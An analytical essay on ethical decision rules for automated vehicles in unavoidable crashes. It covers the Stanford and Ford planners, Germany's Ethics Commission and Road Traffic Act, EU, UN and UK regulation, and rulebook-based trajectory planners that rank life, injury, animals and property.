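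Ranking vehicles above objects causes a similar problem, because the rules protect an empty parked car, which is only property, as much as an occupied one. Suppose a car with a family inside must hit either an empty parked hatchback or a concrete pillar. Under the rules it hits the pillar, although the hatchback would crumple and absorb part of the impact.

Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that their approach won't always produce the best outcome, for example when a minor injury to a pedestrian might harm society less than significant property damage. They reply that unavoidable collisions should be very rare, and that society might accept some worse outcomes in return for cars that clearly put human life first. This answers their own example well, since most people would rather lose a fence than have a pedestrian hurt. It doesn't work in the tree case, because a car that may kill its passenger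 to avoid bruising a pedestrian doesn't put human life first.

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a steering system that estimates the outcome of a collision before it happens and looks for the path with the lowest cost to society. It worked in simulations that varied the car's speed and the numbers of pedestrians and occupants. On a real road, a car often can't detect how many people are in the vehicle ahead. But it measures its own speed and could detect whether anyone is on board, which would be enough to distinguish a fatal crash into a tree from a harmless one. Adding those two facts to the rules would fix the worst cases without the need to estimate a pedestrian's posture.

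### Gerdes and Ford: the duty of care

Gerdes later took a different approach, working with engineers at Ford. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that Ford's policy is always to follow the law, and that the project began with the question of whether this policy should cover automated driving. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues answer that traffic law and the court decisions around it already form a social contract for driving. This contract centres on a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to hurt others. An automated car owes this duty to every road user and may not breach it towards one to help another.

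Under these principles, explicit traffic rules are close to hard constraints. A car may break one only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and breaking the rule endangers nobody else. American law allows this through the necessity defence, which excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater harm. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that no citizen should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held that a driver who prudently leaves the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist commits no offence.

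Gerdes had thus moved away from treating traffic laws as costs. In the Stanford HAI interview, he said that there is no legal basis for an automated car to speed just because human drivers do. A car can still legally get around the blocked lane under some traffic codes, which let drivers cross the centre line to avoid an "obstruction". An engineer may reasonably count a double-parked van as one. D'Amato and colleagues accept that obeying explicit rules may slow traffic, and they want developers to take bad rules to regulators. However, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, argue that rigid rules already handle routine conflicts between legality and comfort poorly, for instance at empty intersections.

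To make the duty of care computable, D'Amato and colleagues draw a margin around the car, whose size depends on speed, road surface and who is nearby. Whoever is about to enter it is the "imminent hazard". If a collision threatens, the planner works down a list:

1. Avoid the collision while keeping the full margin to everyone and obeying the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, give up the margin to the imminent hazard only.
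3. If that fails too, break the traffic code, provided that nobody else comes inside the margin and the car can return to lawful driving or a safe state.
4. If the collision can't be avoided, brake and steer as hard as possible to soften it, still without involving anyone else.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that uses D'Amato and colleagues' planner, on a road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes around. If a vehicle is approaching in that lane, the car stays in its own lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian. The earlier Stanford rules, by contrast, permit hitting a vehicle to avoid a pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that their planner doesn't rank one group of road users above another.

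Gerdes defends this result by asking why someone driving lawfully should be hit because a cyclist made a mistake. He argues that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, and that nobody can reliably predict which collision would do less harm. This argument is persuasive when an adult steps out carelessly, but less so when a small child does. It fails when the automated car caused the danger. D'Amato and colleagues count such cases as imminent hazards too, so a pedestrian who did nothing wrong could bear the whole risk of the car's error.

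The principles are also unclear about property. In one place, D'Amato and colleagues forbid the car to bring any other "road user or object" inside its margin, which would stop it from steering into a fence to save a child. Elsewhere they mention only other road users, which would allow it. They also define harm as any collision, regardless of severity, which makes hitting the fence no better than hitting the child. The necessity defence is more sensible here. Florida's version, which they cite, depends on whether the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused, and harm to a child clearly outweighs damage to a fence.

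## Germany's ethics code and driving law: people before animals and property

Germany allows a driverless car on public roads only if its software gives human life the highest priority in an unavoidable crash. This requirement applies in advance, while a necessity defence lets a court excuse a driver after the event. The law grew out of twenty ethical rules that a government commission wrote in 2017. It is vaguer than those rules, and the two can lead to different results when the choice is between a minor injury and a very large property loss, or when the car could save one person by hurting a bystander.

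### The Ethics Commission's rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met in September 2016, at the request of the German transport minister. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other thirteen members included philosophers, engineers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of the consumer organisations' federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led a working group on unavoidable harm. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's rules in June 2017 in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Two months later the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017).

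The code protects people mainly through rule 5, which requires manufacturers to design cars so that critical situations don't arise. They can do this by improving sensors and brakes, limiting where the car may drive, and making it drive defensively around vulnerable people.

In the dangerous situations that remain, Rule 7 gives top priority to protecting human life and requires the software to "accept damage to animals or property" if this prevents personal injury. The rule applies however minor the injury or expensive the repair, so a car following it would hit a garden fence to spare a child, or even to spare an adult a sprained wrist. In its notes to the rules, the Commission adds that injury is preferable to death, which gives the same three ranks as Goodall's proposal.

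The Commission's members had doubts about putting people before property. If a car avoids a cyclist by hitting a road tanker, the property damage may include an oil spill. A crash that damages electrical equipment could bring down a city's power grid. Either might hurt more people than the manoeuvre saved, and the Commission conceded that a car can't consistently minimise injuries unless it also estimates the injuries that follow from damaged property. It adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases.

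That reason is good enough for the power grid, since no car can identify which roadside cabinet supplies a hospital, but it is less convincing for the tanker. Vehicles carrying dangerous goods in Europe display orange plates, which a camera system that can recognise speed-limit signs could also detect. A carmaker could program the software to treat such a tanker as a danger to people without having to predict the size of the spill.

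### One life against another

Under rule 8, a choice between one human life and another has no standard answer. The Commission thought such cases depend too much on their details for anyone to program a response that is beyond ethical question. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can spare them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver might choose to die to save them. The Commission found it hard to reconcile a programmer making that choice for the driver in advance with the individual's moral self-determination.

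The difficulty is real, but rule 8 gives an engineer nothing to implement. If the software of the car on the hillside has no instruction for the case, the car will do whatever its ordinary collision avoidance produces, which is probably to brake in its lane. What then happens to the children is as much a result of somebody's programming as what would happen to the driver if the car went off the cliff.

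Rule 9 is firmer and forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a car may not steer towards young men because they are more likely to survive. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. The next sentence seems to partly relax these bans: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

The Commission reconciled the two sentences by distinguishing car software from a case the Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2006. The court struck down a provision that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that this would have made the passengers mere instruments for rescuing others. The Commission accepted this, but reasoned that the air force knows who will die when it aims at a plane, whereas nobody yet knows who the victims will be when a programmer tells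 every car to keep their number low. Each person also has reason to want that instruction because it makes them safer. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

The argument works only if the instruction meets the demanding condition of reducing the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose that 100,000 people in a city cycle, mostly alone, and another 100,000 ride in shared taxis. If cars ignore how many people are at risk, five people in each group die over ten years. If cars always steer towards the smaller group, two taxi passengers and six cyclists die over the same period. In this invented example, total deaths drop from ten to eight, but every cyclist becomes less safe, so the cyclists would have had no reason to agree to the program beforehand.

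The Commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It regarded killing or seriously injuring someone as wrong without exception. It left open the case in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many of them survive. For example, a car with failed brakes that is heading for three people might be able to steer so that it hits only one of them. Choosing the path that would kill the fewest people seemed reasonable to the Commission in such a case, but its members couldn't agree on every point and asked for further study.

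### Section 1e, clause by clause

In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. They allow cars without a driver in approved operating areas, under a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre from outside it. Section 1e(2) lists what the equipment of such a car must be able to do. Under number 2, the car must obey the traffic rules and have an accident-avoidance system with three properties. Translated from the official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), they are roughly these:

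- (a) Its purpose is to avoid harm and to reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one or another of several different legal interests, it takes the importance of those interests into account, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- (c) If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it adds no further weighting based on personal features.

A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health, liberty or property. Clause (a) applies to every crash, including those that threaten only minor property damage. Clause (b) puts human life first. It requires the car to take the "importance" of other legal interests into account, but doesn't rank health, animals and property against one another.

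The explanation attached to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), cites the Commission's rule 7 as the basis for clause (b) but restates only the priority for human life. Neither the clause nor its explanation includes the rule's instruction to accept damage to animals or property in order to prevent an injury. The government preferred an abstract rule because no list of particular dilemmas could be complete.

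The omission matters when a car must either bruise someone's arm or wreck €200 million worth of equipment. Under rule 7, the car must wreck the equipment. The Act's priority for life doesn't apply, because neither option threatens a life, so the car must only take account of the importance of avoiding the bruise and of preserving the equipment. A manufacturer could defend either choice under the Act. No court would hesitate to put a broken leg before a fence, but the wording of clause (b) doesn't settle even that case.

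| Question | Commission's code (2017) | Road Traffic Act (since 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Human life or property | Life first | Life first |
| Minor injury or very large property loss | Accept the property loss | No fixed order |
| Animals | Below people; higher animals above simple property damage | No mention |
| Age, gender, constitution | No distinction in any unavoidable accident | No weighting when lives are in danger |
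| Fewer victims | May be justifiable | No mention |
| Uninvolved people | Nobody may sacrifice them | No rule for unavoidable crashes |

The ban on using personal features is also narrower in the Act. Clause (c) covers dangers to life, so its wording doesn't rule out programming a car to break a young person's arm rather than an old person's. The government gives the same examples of personal features as the Commission: age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Wearing a helmet isn't among them, so a car that deliberately hit the helmeted motorcyclist might comply with the Act.

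Other parts of section 1e deal with milder conflicts, such as the blocked lane that Gerdes and Thornton simulated. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on and propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor. In the explanation to the 2021 bill, the German government gives the example of an obstacle on a road with a solid centre line. The supervisor, who is human, then decides whether the car may go round it. The car must refuse a manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor if it would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic. Danger to property is not a ground for refusal under that clause, so people come before property there too.

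To show that a car follows the ranking, the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that it meets section 1e(2), and the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the permit. The vehicle's keeper must store data after accidents, near-misses and unplanned swerves. The data listed in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text include position, speed, acceleration, weather and any commands sent from outside, but not the objects the car recognised or the trajectories it rejected. An investigator could establish that the car swerved into a fence, but would need the manufacturer's own records to learn whether the software had detected a child. Goodall's third phase, in which the vehicle explains its decisions in ordinary language, would have supplied this missing information.

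There has been little to investigate so far. The German parliament's research service found in May 2026 that no manufacturer had introduced driverless cars in Germany in significant numbers, though many cities were running trials in public transport (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). It also reported that Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced they would withdraw their less advanced systems, which still need a driver on standby, because of high costs and weak demand.

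### What the fence's owner has to put up with

Section 904 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, requires owners to tolerate damage to their property, such as a fence, if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately greater. Owners can claim compensation afterwards. Section 228 gives more latitude to someone who damages the very thing that causes the danger, such as a trailer rolling downhill, because the damage only has to stay in proportion to the danger.

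Section 34 of the Criminal Code applies the same idea to crimes in general. An act that would otherwise be an offence is lawful if it is the only way to avert a present danger and the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Law students practise this on the case of a driver who runs over some sheep to avoid a child. Section 228 doesn't apply because the sheep posed no danger, but the child's life clearly outweighs the sheep.

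Compensation makes it easier to accept that property comes last, since money can fully make up for a broken fence but not for a death or most injuries. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the keeper of a vehicle in Germany is liable for the injuries and property damage it causes regardless of fault, and that a defect in the automation is normally no excuse. The fence's owner can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving anything about the software.

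These doctrines usually put health above property, but the ranking is not strict, because all of them compare amounts of harm and a big enough difference can reverse the order. Section 904 would hardly oblige an owner to lose €200 million worth of equipment to save a stranger from a bruise, because the bruise is not the disproportionately greater harm. German criminal lawyers also generally accept that somebody may cause a slight injury to prevent an enormous loss of property, for example by shoving a bystander aside to reach a fire alarm in a burning warehouse.

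Clause (b) of the Road Traffic Act fits this tradition better than rule 7 does. The most natural reading is that the law puts life strictly first and weighs other interests against one another. In engineering terms, this is a mixed design, with a hard rule for deaths and a weighted sum for the rest, but the Act doesn't specify the weights.

Necessity is also hard to apply to software because it justifies acts done in the face of a present danger, and a programmer writing code two years before a crash faces none. The Commission similarly observed in rule 8 that courts judge emergencies in hindsight and by their special circumstances, and that such judgments are hard to turn into general instructions. Section 1e(2) at least gives the programmer a legal basis for programming the car to hit a fence rather than a person.

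### Harming someone who was never in danger

The three values on their own don't distinguish between a person already in the car's path and a person standing safely to one side. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and will probably die unless the car mounts the pavement, where it would break a bystander's leg. Saving a life ranks above avoiding an injury, so under the ranking the car should mount the pavement.

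German criminal law is more restrictive. In the textbook case, a patient will die without a transfusion of a rare blood type, and the only suitable donor, a passer-by, refuses. Most criminal lawyers deny that a doctor may take the blood by force, even though a needle does almost no harm, because the donor has nothing to do with the emergency and would serve merely as a source of blood. Section 34 allows this view because it requires the act to be an appropriate means of averting the danger as well as to protect the weightier interest.

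The last sentence of rule 9 extends this protection to traffic by forbidding people who take part in creating the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who don't. Since the Commission treats serious injury like killing, the bystander on the pavement should be safe from the car. The Act has no such rule, and clause (b), read alone, puts the pedestrian's life above the bystander's leg and so favours steering onto the pavement. The code and the statute therefore conflict unless a court reads the Commission's limit into the clause. A court might do so, because the government wrote that the clause must respect human dignity and the right to life and bodily integrity.

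Rule 9 lets people on a pavement rely on cars staying off it, but it may also mean that somebody dies to spare somebody else a fracture. It is also hard to tell who counts as uninvolved. A person at a bus stop clearly does, but a cyclist in the next lane takes part in traffic while creating very little of its danger. The planner that D'Amato and colleagues later designed protects third parties in a similar way, but lets the risk fall on whoever caused the emergency, even if that is a child. The Commission instead separates people who create traffic risks from those who don't, so the car's passengers get less protection and the child most likely gets more.

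According to BMVI, nobody has a duty to give up their own life for others merely because they are using a car, so self-protection doesn't automatically rank below the protection of innocent people. Given this and the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people, the car in the hillside case may not be programmed on the principle that its driver must die for the children, nor may it sacrifice the children to save the driver.

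Under German law, a driver who kills someone to escape death, or to save a relative or another close person, acts unlawfully. Section 35 of the Criminal Code can still excuse the driver, because people aren't expected to be heroic. This excuse doesn't extend to a manufacturer, which acts neither out of fear nor to protect someone close to it. The Commission instead drew on product law and compared crash software with airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to reduce that risk.

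### Dogs, deer and parked cars

Rule 7 groups animals with property, which is open to the objection that animals can suffer. A planner that followed the rule and then minimised the cost of repair and replacement would run over a €500 dog to avoid €1,500 of damage to a parked car. German law treats animals and property differently. Under the Civil Code, animals are not things, although most rules about things apply to them, and a clause in the constitution protects them.

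Rule 7 compares animals and property only with people, but the Commission's notes also compare them with each other. Because animals can feel, the members thought that "highly developed animals" should always have priority over "simple (calculable) damage to property", provided that no person could get hurt. The word "simple" presumably excludes damage to something like the power grid, which would still have priority over an animal. Under this rule, a car should hit a parked car rather than a dog. This makes four ranks, from highest to lowest: human life, human injury, higher animals and property.

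Crashes with wildlife are common, as Goodall's figures show, so these cases will come up far more often than ones involving cliffs. But the proviso that no person could get hurt is hard to satisfy. Braking hard for a deer can injure a passenger or cause a rear-end collision, and on a busy road the chance is never zero. German traffic law already forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when others are behind them, and courts have often refused to accept a small animal as a compelling reason. If a programmer took "ruled out" literally, the third rank would matter only on empty roads at low speed. A workable rule would need a threshold below which the car ignores the risk to people, and the Commission didn't set one.

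Hitting a large animal can also kill the people in the car, so avoiding a deer at 100 km/h falls partly under the rule of saving lives, as avoiding a tree does.

The notes don't address a harder objection to rule 7. Under the rule, a car should drive through a flock of sheep if stopping in time would bruise one passenger's shoulder. The Commission argues that animals can't have the same status as humans. This supports putting a human life above an animal's life, but it doesn't show that the slightest human injury outweighs any number of animal deaths. Many passengers would probably accept the bruise. The Road Traffic Act is more flexible, if only because it doesn't mention animals, so a car that takes the "importance" of legal interests into account could stop for the sheep.

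### Rules in the EU, the UN and Britain

Since 2022 the EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Its technical annex repeats Germany's clause (c) almost word for word. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. Unlike Germany's Act, the annex also bars the system from subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of those inside. A manufacturer that quietly favoured its own customers, as Goodall feared, would break that rule. Under the annex, designers should also consider how vulnerable the road users involved are. None of these three provisions ranks people against objects.

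The regulation applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, and to automated parking. In May 2026, manufacturers could use it only for small series, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages put at 1,500 vehicles a year across the EU.

Under a bill from January 2026, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a driverless car can operate with an EU type approval, or a comparable one, instead of the German permit. The resulting Act is dated 12 May 2026, as the amended ordinance on driverless cars shows (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022)). The Act did not change the ranking in section 1e(2). A car with EU approval is still legally required to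 meet that section, because a driverless car has to meet all the conditions for operation. But the German authority checks section 1e(2) when it issues its own permit, which a car with EU approval doesn't need. It is therefore uncertain who would check whether such a car puts human life above property.

A United Nations forum approved the first worldwide regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as number 185. Under the treaty behind such regulations, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026.

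Regulation 185 rests on a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also considered a parallel text for countries outside that treaty. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), that text requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Such evidence shows whether a car is safe overall much better than a declaration of priorities does. It shows less about how the car ranks harms, because unavoidable crashes are too rare to change the totals much. Two cars with the same injury rate per million kilometres could therefore treat the fence, the dog and the bystander quite differently.

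Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't rank life, injury and property, but a careful and competent driver would hit a fence rather than a child, so an authorised car should too. The standard is less helpful for the choice between a bruise and €200 million of property damage, because few drivers have ever faced such a choice and there is no settled practice to compare the car with.

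## Rulebooks: nuTonomy's formal language for ranking driving rules

Germany's Road Traffic Act puts human life first but sets no fixed order for health, animals and property. Engineers can't encode this directly as a weighted sum, which needs a weight for every harm, or as a strict ranking, which needs a place for every harm. nuTonomy, a self-driving-car company then owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, developed a notation called a rulebook that can leave the order of some harms unspecified. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the notation and how the company's cars used it.

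### Scores instead of prohibitions

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each outcome a number, where zero means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation. An outcome is the whole course of events, including the movements of everybody around the car. The rules don't exclude any outcome as infeasible, because a car with only bad options still has to pick the least bad one.

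If a rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h scored 1 for any violation, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to do so only slightly. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. Ten seconds at 50 km/h is worse than four seconds at 70 km/h on the first score (10 against 4) but better on the second (50 against 100). For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody still slows down as much as possible.

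Formally, a rulebook is a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩. R is a finite set of rules, and r ≤ r′ means that rule r′ ranks at least as high as rule r. The relation ≤ is a preorder, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if b ranks at least as high as a, and c at least as high as b, then c ranks at least as high as a. A preorder doesn't have to relate every pair of rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

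for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some more important rule. Outcome x beats y if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, this is a strict ranking. Censi and colleagues prove that the comparisons cannot run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

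### Five rules and three outcomes

A small rulebook could contain five rules: saving lives, avoiding injuries, avoiding property damage, keeping to the lane and comfort. Suppose saving lives ranks above avoiding injuries, which ranks above both avoiding property damage and keeping to the lane. Those last two rank above comfort, but the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car, with the centre line on the left and a parked van jutting into the lane on the right. The car can brake in a straight line and knock the pedestrian over, squeeze past on the right and scrape the van, or cross the centre line, where there is no oncoming traffic. The scores below are invented.

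| Outcome | Deaths | People injured | Property damage | Time outside lane | Braking beyond comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight | 0 | 1 | €0 | 0 s | 4 m/s² |
| B: scrape the van | 0 | 0 | €900 | 0 s | 2 m/s² |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 0 | €0 | 1.5 s | 2 m/s² |

B beats A because it does better on injuries, which rank above property damage, where it does worse. C beats A in the same way, since its only disadvantage is the time outside the lane. B and C can't be ranked against each other, because they tie on both higher rules, B does worse on property damage, and C does worse on lane keeping. The rulebook therefore excludes A and lets the car choose either B or C.

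Giving property and lane keeping equal rank wouldn't settle the choice either. It would also commit engineers to trading the two rules off against each other, and they couldn't later put one strictly above the other. If they leave the rules incomparable, they can still rank either one higher or make them equal.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives examples of rules with equal rank and rules that are incomparable. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank, while the safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable. The German Ethics Commission did rank property and animals, at least for higher animals and simple damage, so a company following the Commission would have to add that ranking.

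### Who fills in the rest

Censi and colleagues allow three operations on an existing rulebook:

- Priority refinement adds an order between rules that had none.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference of the original rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish the five-rule example as it stands and leave the rest to manufacturers. None of their cars would hit the pedestrian, but their other choices could differ. If one company ranked property above lane keeping, its car would cross the line. If another chose the reverse order, its car would scrape the van. A third company could rank the two rules equally and add their scores. At €1,000 per second outside the lane, crossing the line would score 1,500 and scraping the van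 900, so the car would scrape the van. At €300 per second, crossing the line would score only 450, so the car would cross it.

A new rule has to go at the bottom because anywhere else it could undo the regulator's priorities. Suppose a company adds a rule against damaging its own car. If that rule ranks above injuries, the car may brake straight into the pedestrian to avoid scraping the van. Even if the rule is left unranked, scraping the van would no longer count as better than hitting the pedestrian.

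In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for a limited operational design domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and, in the version of the paper on Aptiv's website, comfort and service at the bottom. They considered everything in between open for discussion, and wanted national regulations, not engineers, to set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* likewise describes rulebooks that differ from country to country.

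The proof guarantees the order of the rules only if their scores stay the same. If a company could define injury itself, it could count only impacts above a certain energy, and its car could then knock over a pedestrian in a weaker impact to avoid damaging a van. A regulator therefore has to set how the top rules are scored as well as their order.

### Fault above impact speed

A rulebook can also rank considerations other than the three values, as one of nuTonomy's experiments shows. A Renault Zoe test car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when the engineers tested its planner by simulating the sudden appearance of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the Zoe needed almost 13 metres to stop and a collision was unavoidable.

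With a single collision rule that scored the speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The engineers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the Zoe's fault above avoiding those caused by others. With the new rules, the planner stayed in its lane and, at a higher speed, hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

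The second choice is defensible, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. D'Amato and colleagues would also avoid involving that driver. But the fairer choice led to a harder crash. The added harm is probably small at these speeds, but the ranking would be the same at 100 km/h, where the extra speed might kill somebody.

### Finding the best trajectory in a tenth of a second

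A rulebook defines which outcome is best, but the car still has to find that outcome while moving. The obvious method is to check every combination of kept and broken rules. For N rules, this can mean solving 2ᴺ optimisation problems, or 64 for six rules.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to two steps. Its planner gives points for each rule that a trajectory keeps, and each rule is worth slightly more than all the rules below it together. With six rules and the paper's base of 2.01, the top rule is worth 2.01⁶, or about 65.9 points, and the other five add up to 63.3. The planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories and picks the best, then refines it.

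They tested it in simulation with six rules, ranked in this order: no collision, no crossing a solid line, no crossing a dashed line, alignment with the lane, a minimum speed and a maximum speed. In each test the car came up behind a stationary vehicle. When it was going too fast to stop and the next lane had a gap, it crossed the dashed line. When another car filled the gap, it crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it did, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. Computing each plan took less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and less than 0.14 seconds in further tests at an intersection with a seventh rule about stop signs. The planner was given the other vehicles' movements in advance, which a real car wouldn't have.

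The points also depend almost entirely on whether a trajectory breaks a rule, not on how badly. If every trajectory ended in a collision, this planner would choose a hard crash inside its lane over a gentle one across the line. nuTonomy's graded scores avoid this mistake.

A planner can only rank the futures it considers. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car that legally starts to overtake a long truck and then reaches a no-overtaking sign with no room to get back. The paper's planner combines a rule hierarchy with learning, so the car returns to its lane as soon as the sign comes within sensor range.

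Two planners from 2026 show that engineers still have to choose between speed and strictness. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency). Its planner uses soft constraints, with a much larger penalty for each higher tier. It replanned ten times a second in 150 simulated scenes built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 80 metres. With a limit of 90 milliseconds on the solver, the slowest calculation took 104 milliseconds, and about 12% of calculations stopped at the limit with the best answer found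 so far.

On 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's compliance was on average only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. It did worse on some rules, falling 2.3 points below them on speed limits and 2.1 on staying on the drivable surface. Hajieghrary and colleagues also say that their penalties, like any weighted sum, only bias the planner towards the order. The penalties square each violation, so very small ones add almost nothing to the total.

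Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, keeps the order strict by working down the rules one level at a time and discarding trajectories that can't be the best at that level. The test was a highway merge at 15 m/s into a gap between two cars, with 200 simulated variations in how the other drivers reacted, including some who didn't react at all. The four rules, in order of priority, were avoiding collisions, not forcing the car behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second headway, and comfort, each with a threshold of acceptable risk. The starting trajectory made the car behind brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold allowed. In less than a millisecond, the planner found a trajectory that satisfied the braking rule. It reached its final trajectory, which broke only the comfort rule, within 22 of the 50 milliseconds allowed.

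But the 50 milliseconds don't include the time spent simulating other drivers, which the planner needed for about 370 risk evaluations per plan. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace the simulation in practice, but the network's errors would weaken the guarantees. The thresholds were also generous. The three-second headway rule allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so a one-second gap could satisfy it.

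One step of the test doesn't fit nuTonomy's original definition. Wongpiromsarn merged the front and rear headway rules by taking the larger violation. Censi and colleagues require a merged score to get worse whenever either of its parts does, but the larger violation stays the same when only the smaller one gets worse. If the gap behind is 2.5 seconds too short, the merged score is the same whether the gap in front is perfect or 2.4 seconds too short.

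These tests are good evidence that a car can apply a ranking of driving rules quickly enough. We can learn little from them about the three values, because Veer and colleagues' tests, Hajieghrary and colleagues' tests and Wongpiromsarn's merging test had no separate rules for harming people and damaging property.

### One joule against a shopfront

*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) defines a strict ranking without any allowance for near ties, and two unavoidable collisions will hardly ever transfer exactly the same energy. Suppose that braking straight would transfer 300 joules to a pedestrian, while swerving would transfer 299 and also wreck an €80,000 shopfront. A strict ranking requires the car to swerve to spare the pedestrian one joule, roughly the energy of a small apple falling one metre.

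The natural repair is to ignore small differences, but this can bring back the circles that rulebooks are supposed to prevent. Say that the car treats energies within 5 joules of each other as equal and then compares property damage:

| Trajectory | Energy to pedestrian | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| P | 300 J | €3,000 |
| Q | 304 J | €2,000 |
| R | 308 J | €1,000 |

Q beats P because it is cheaper, and R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because their energies differ by 8 joules, so whichever trajectory the car picks, another one beats it.

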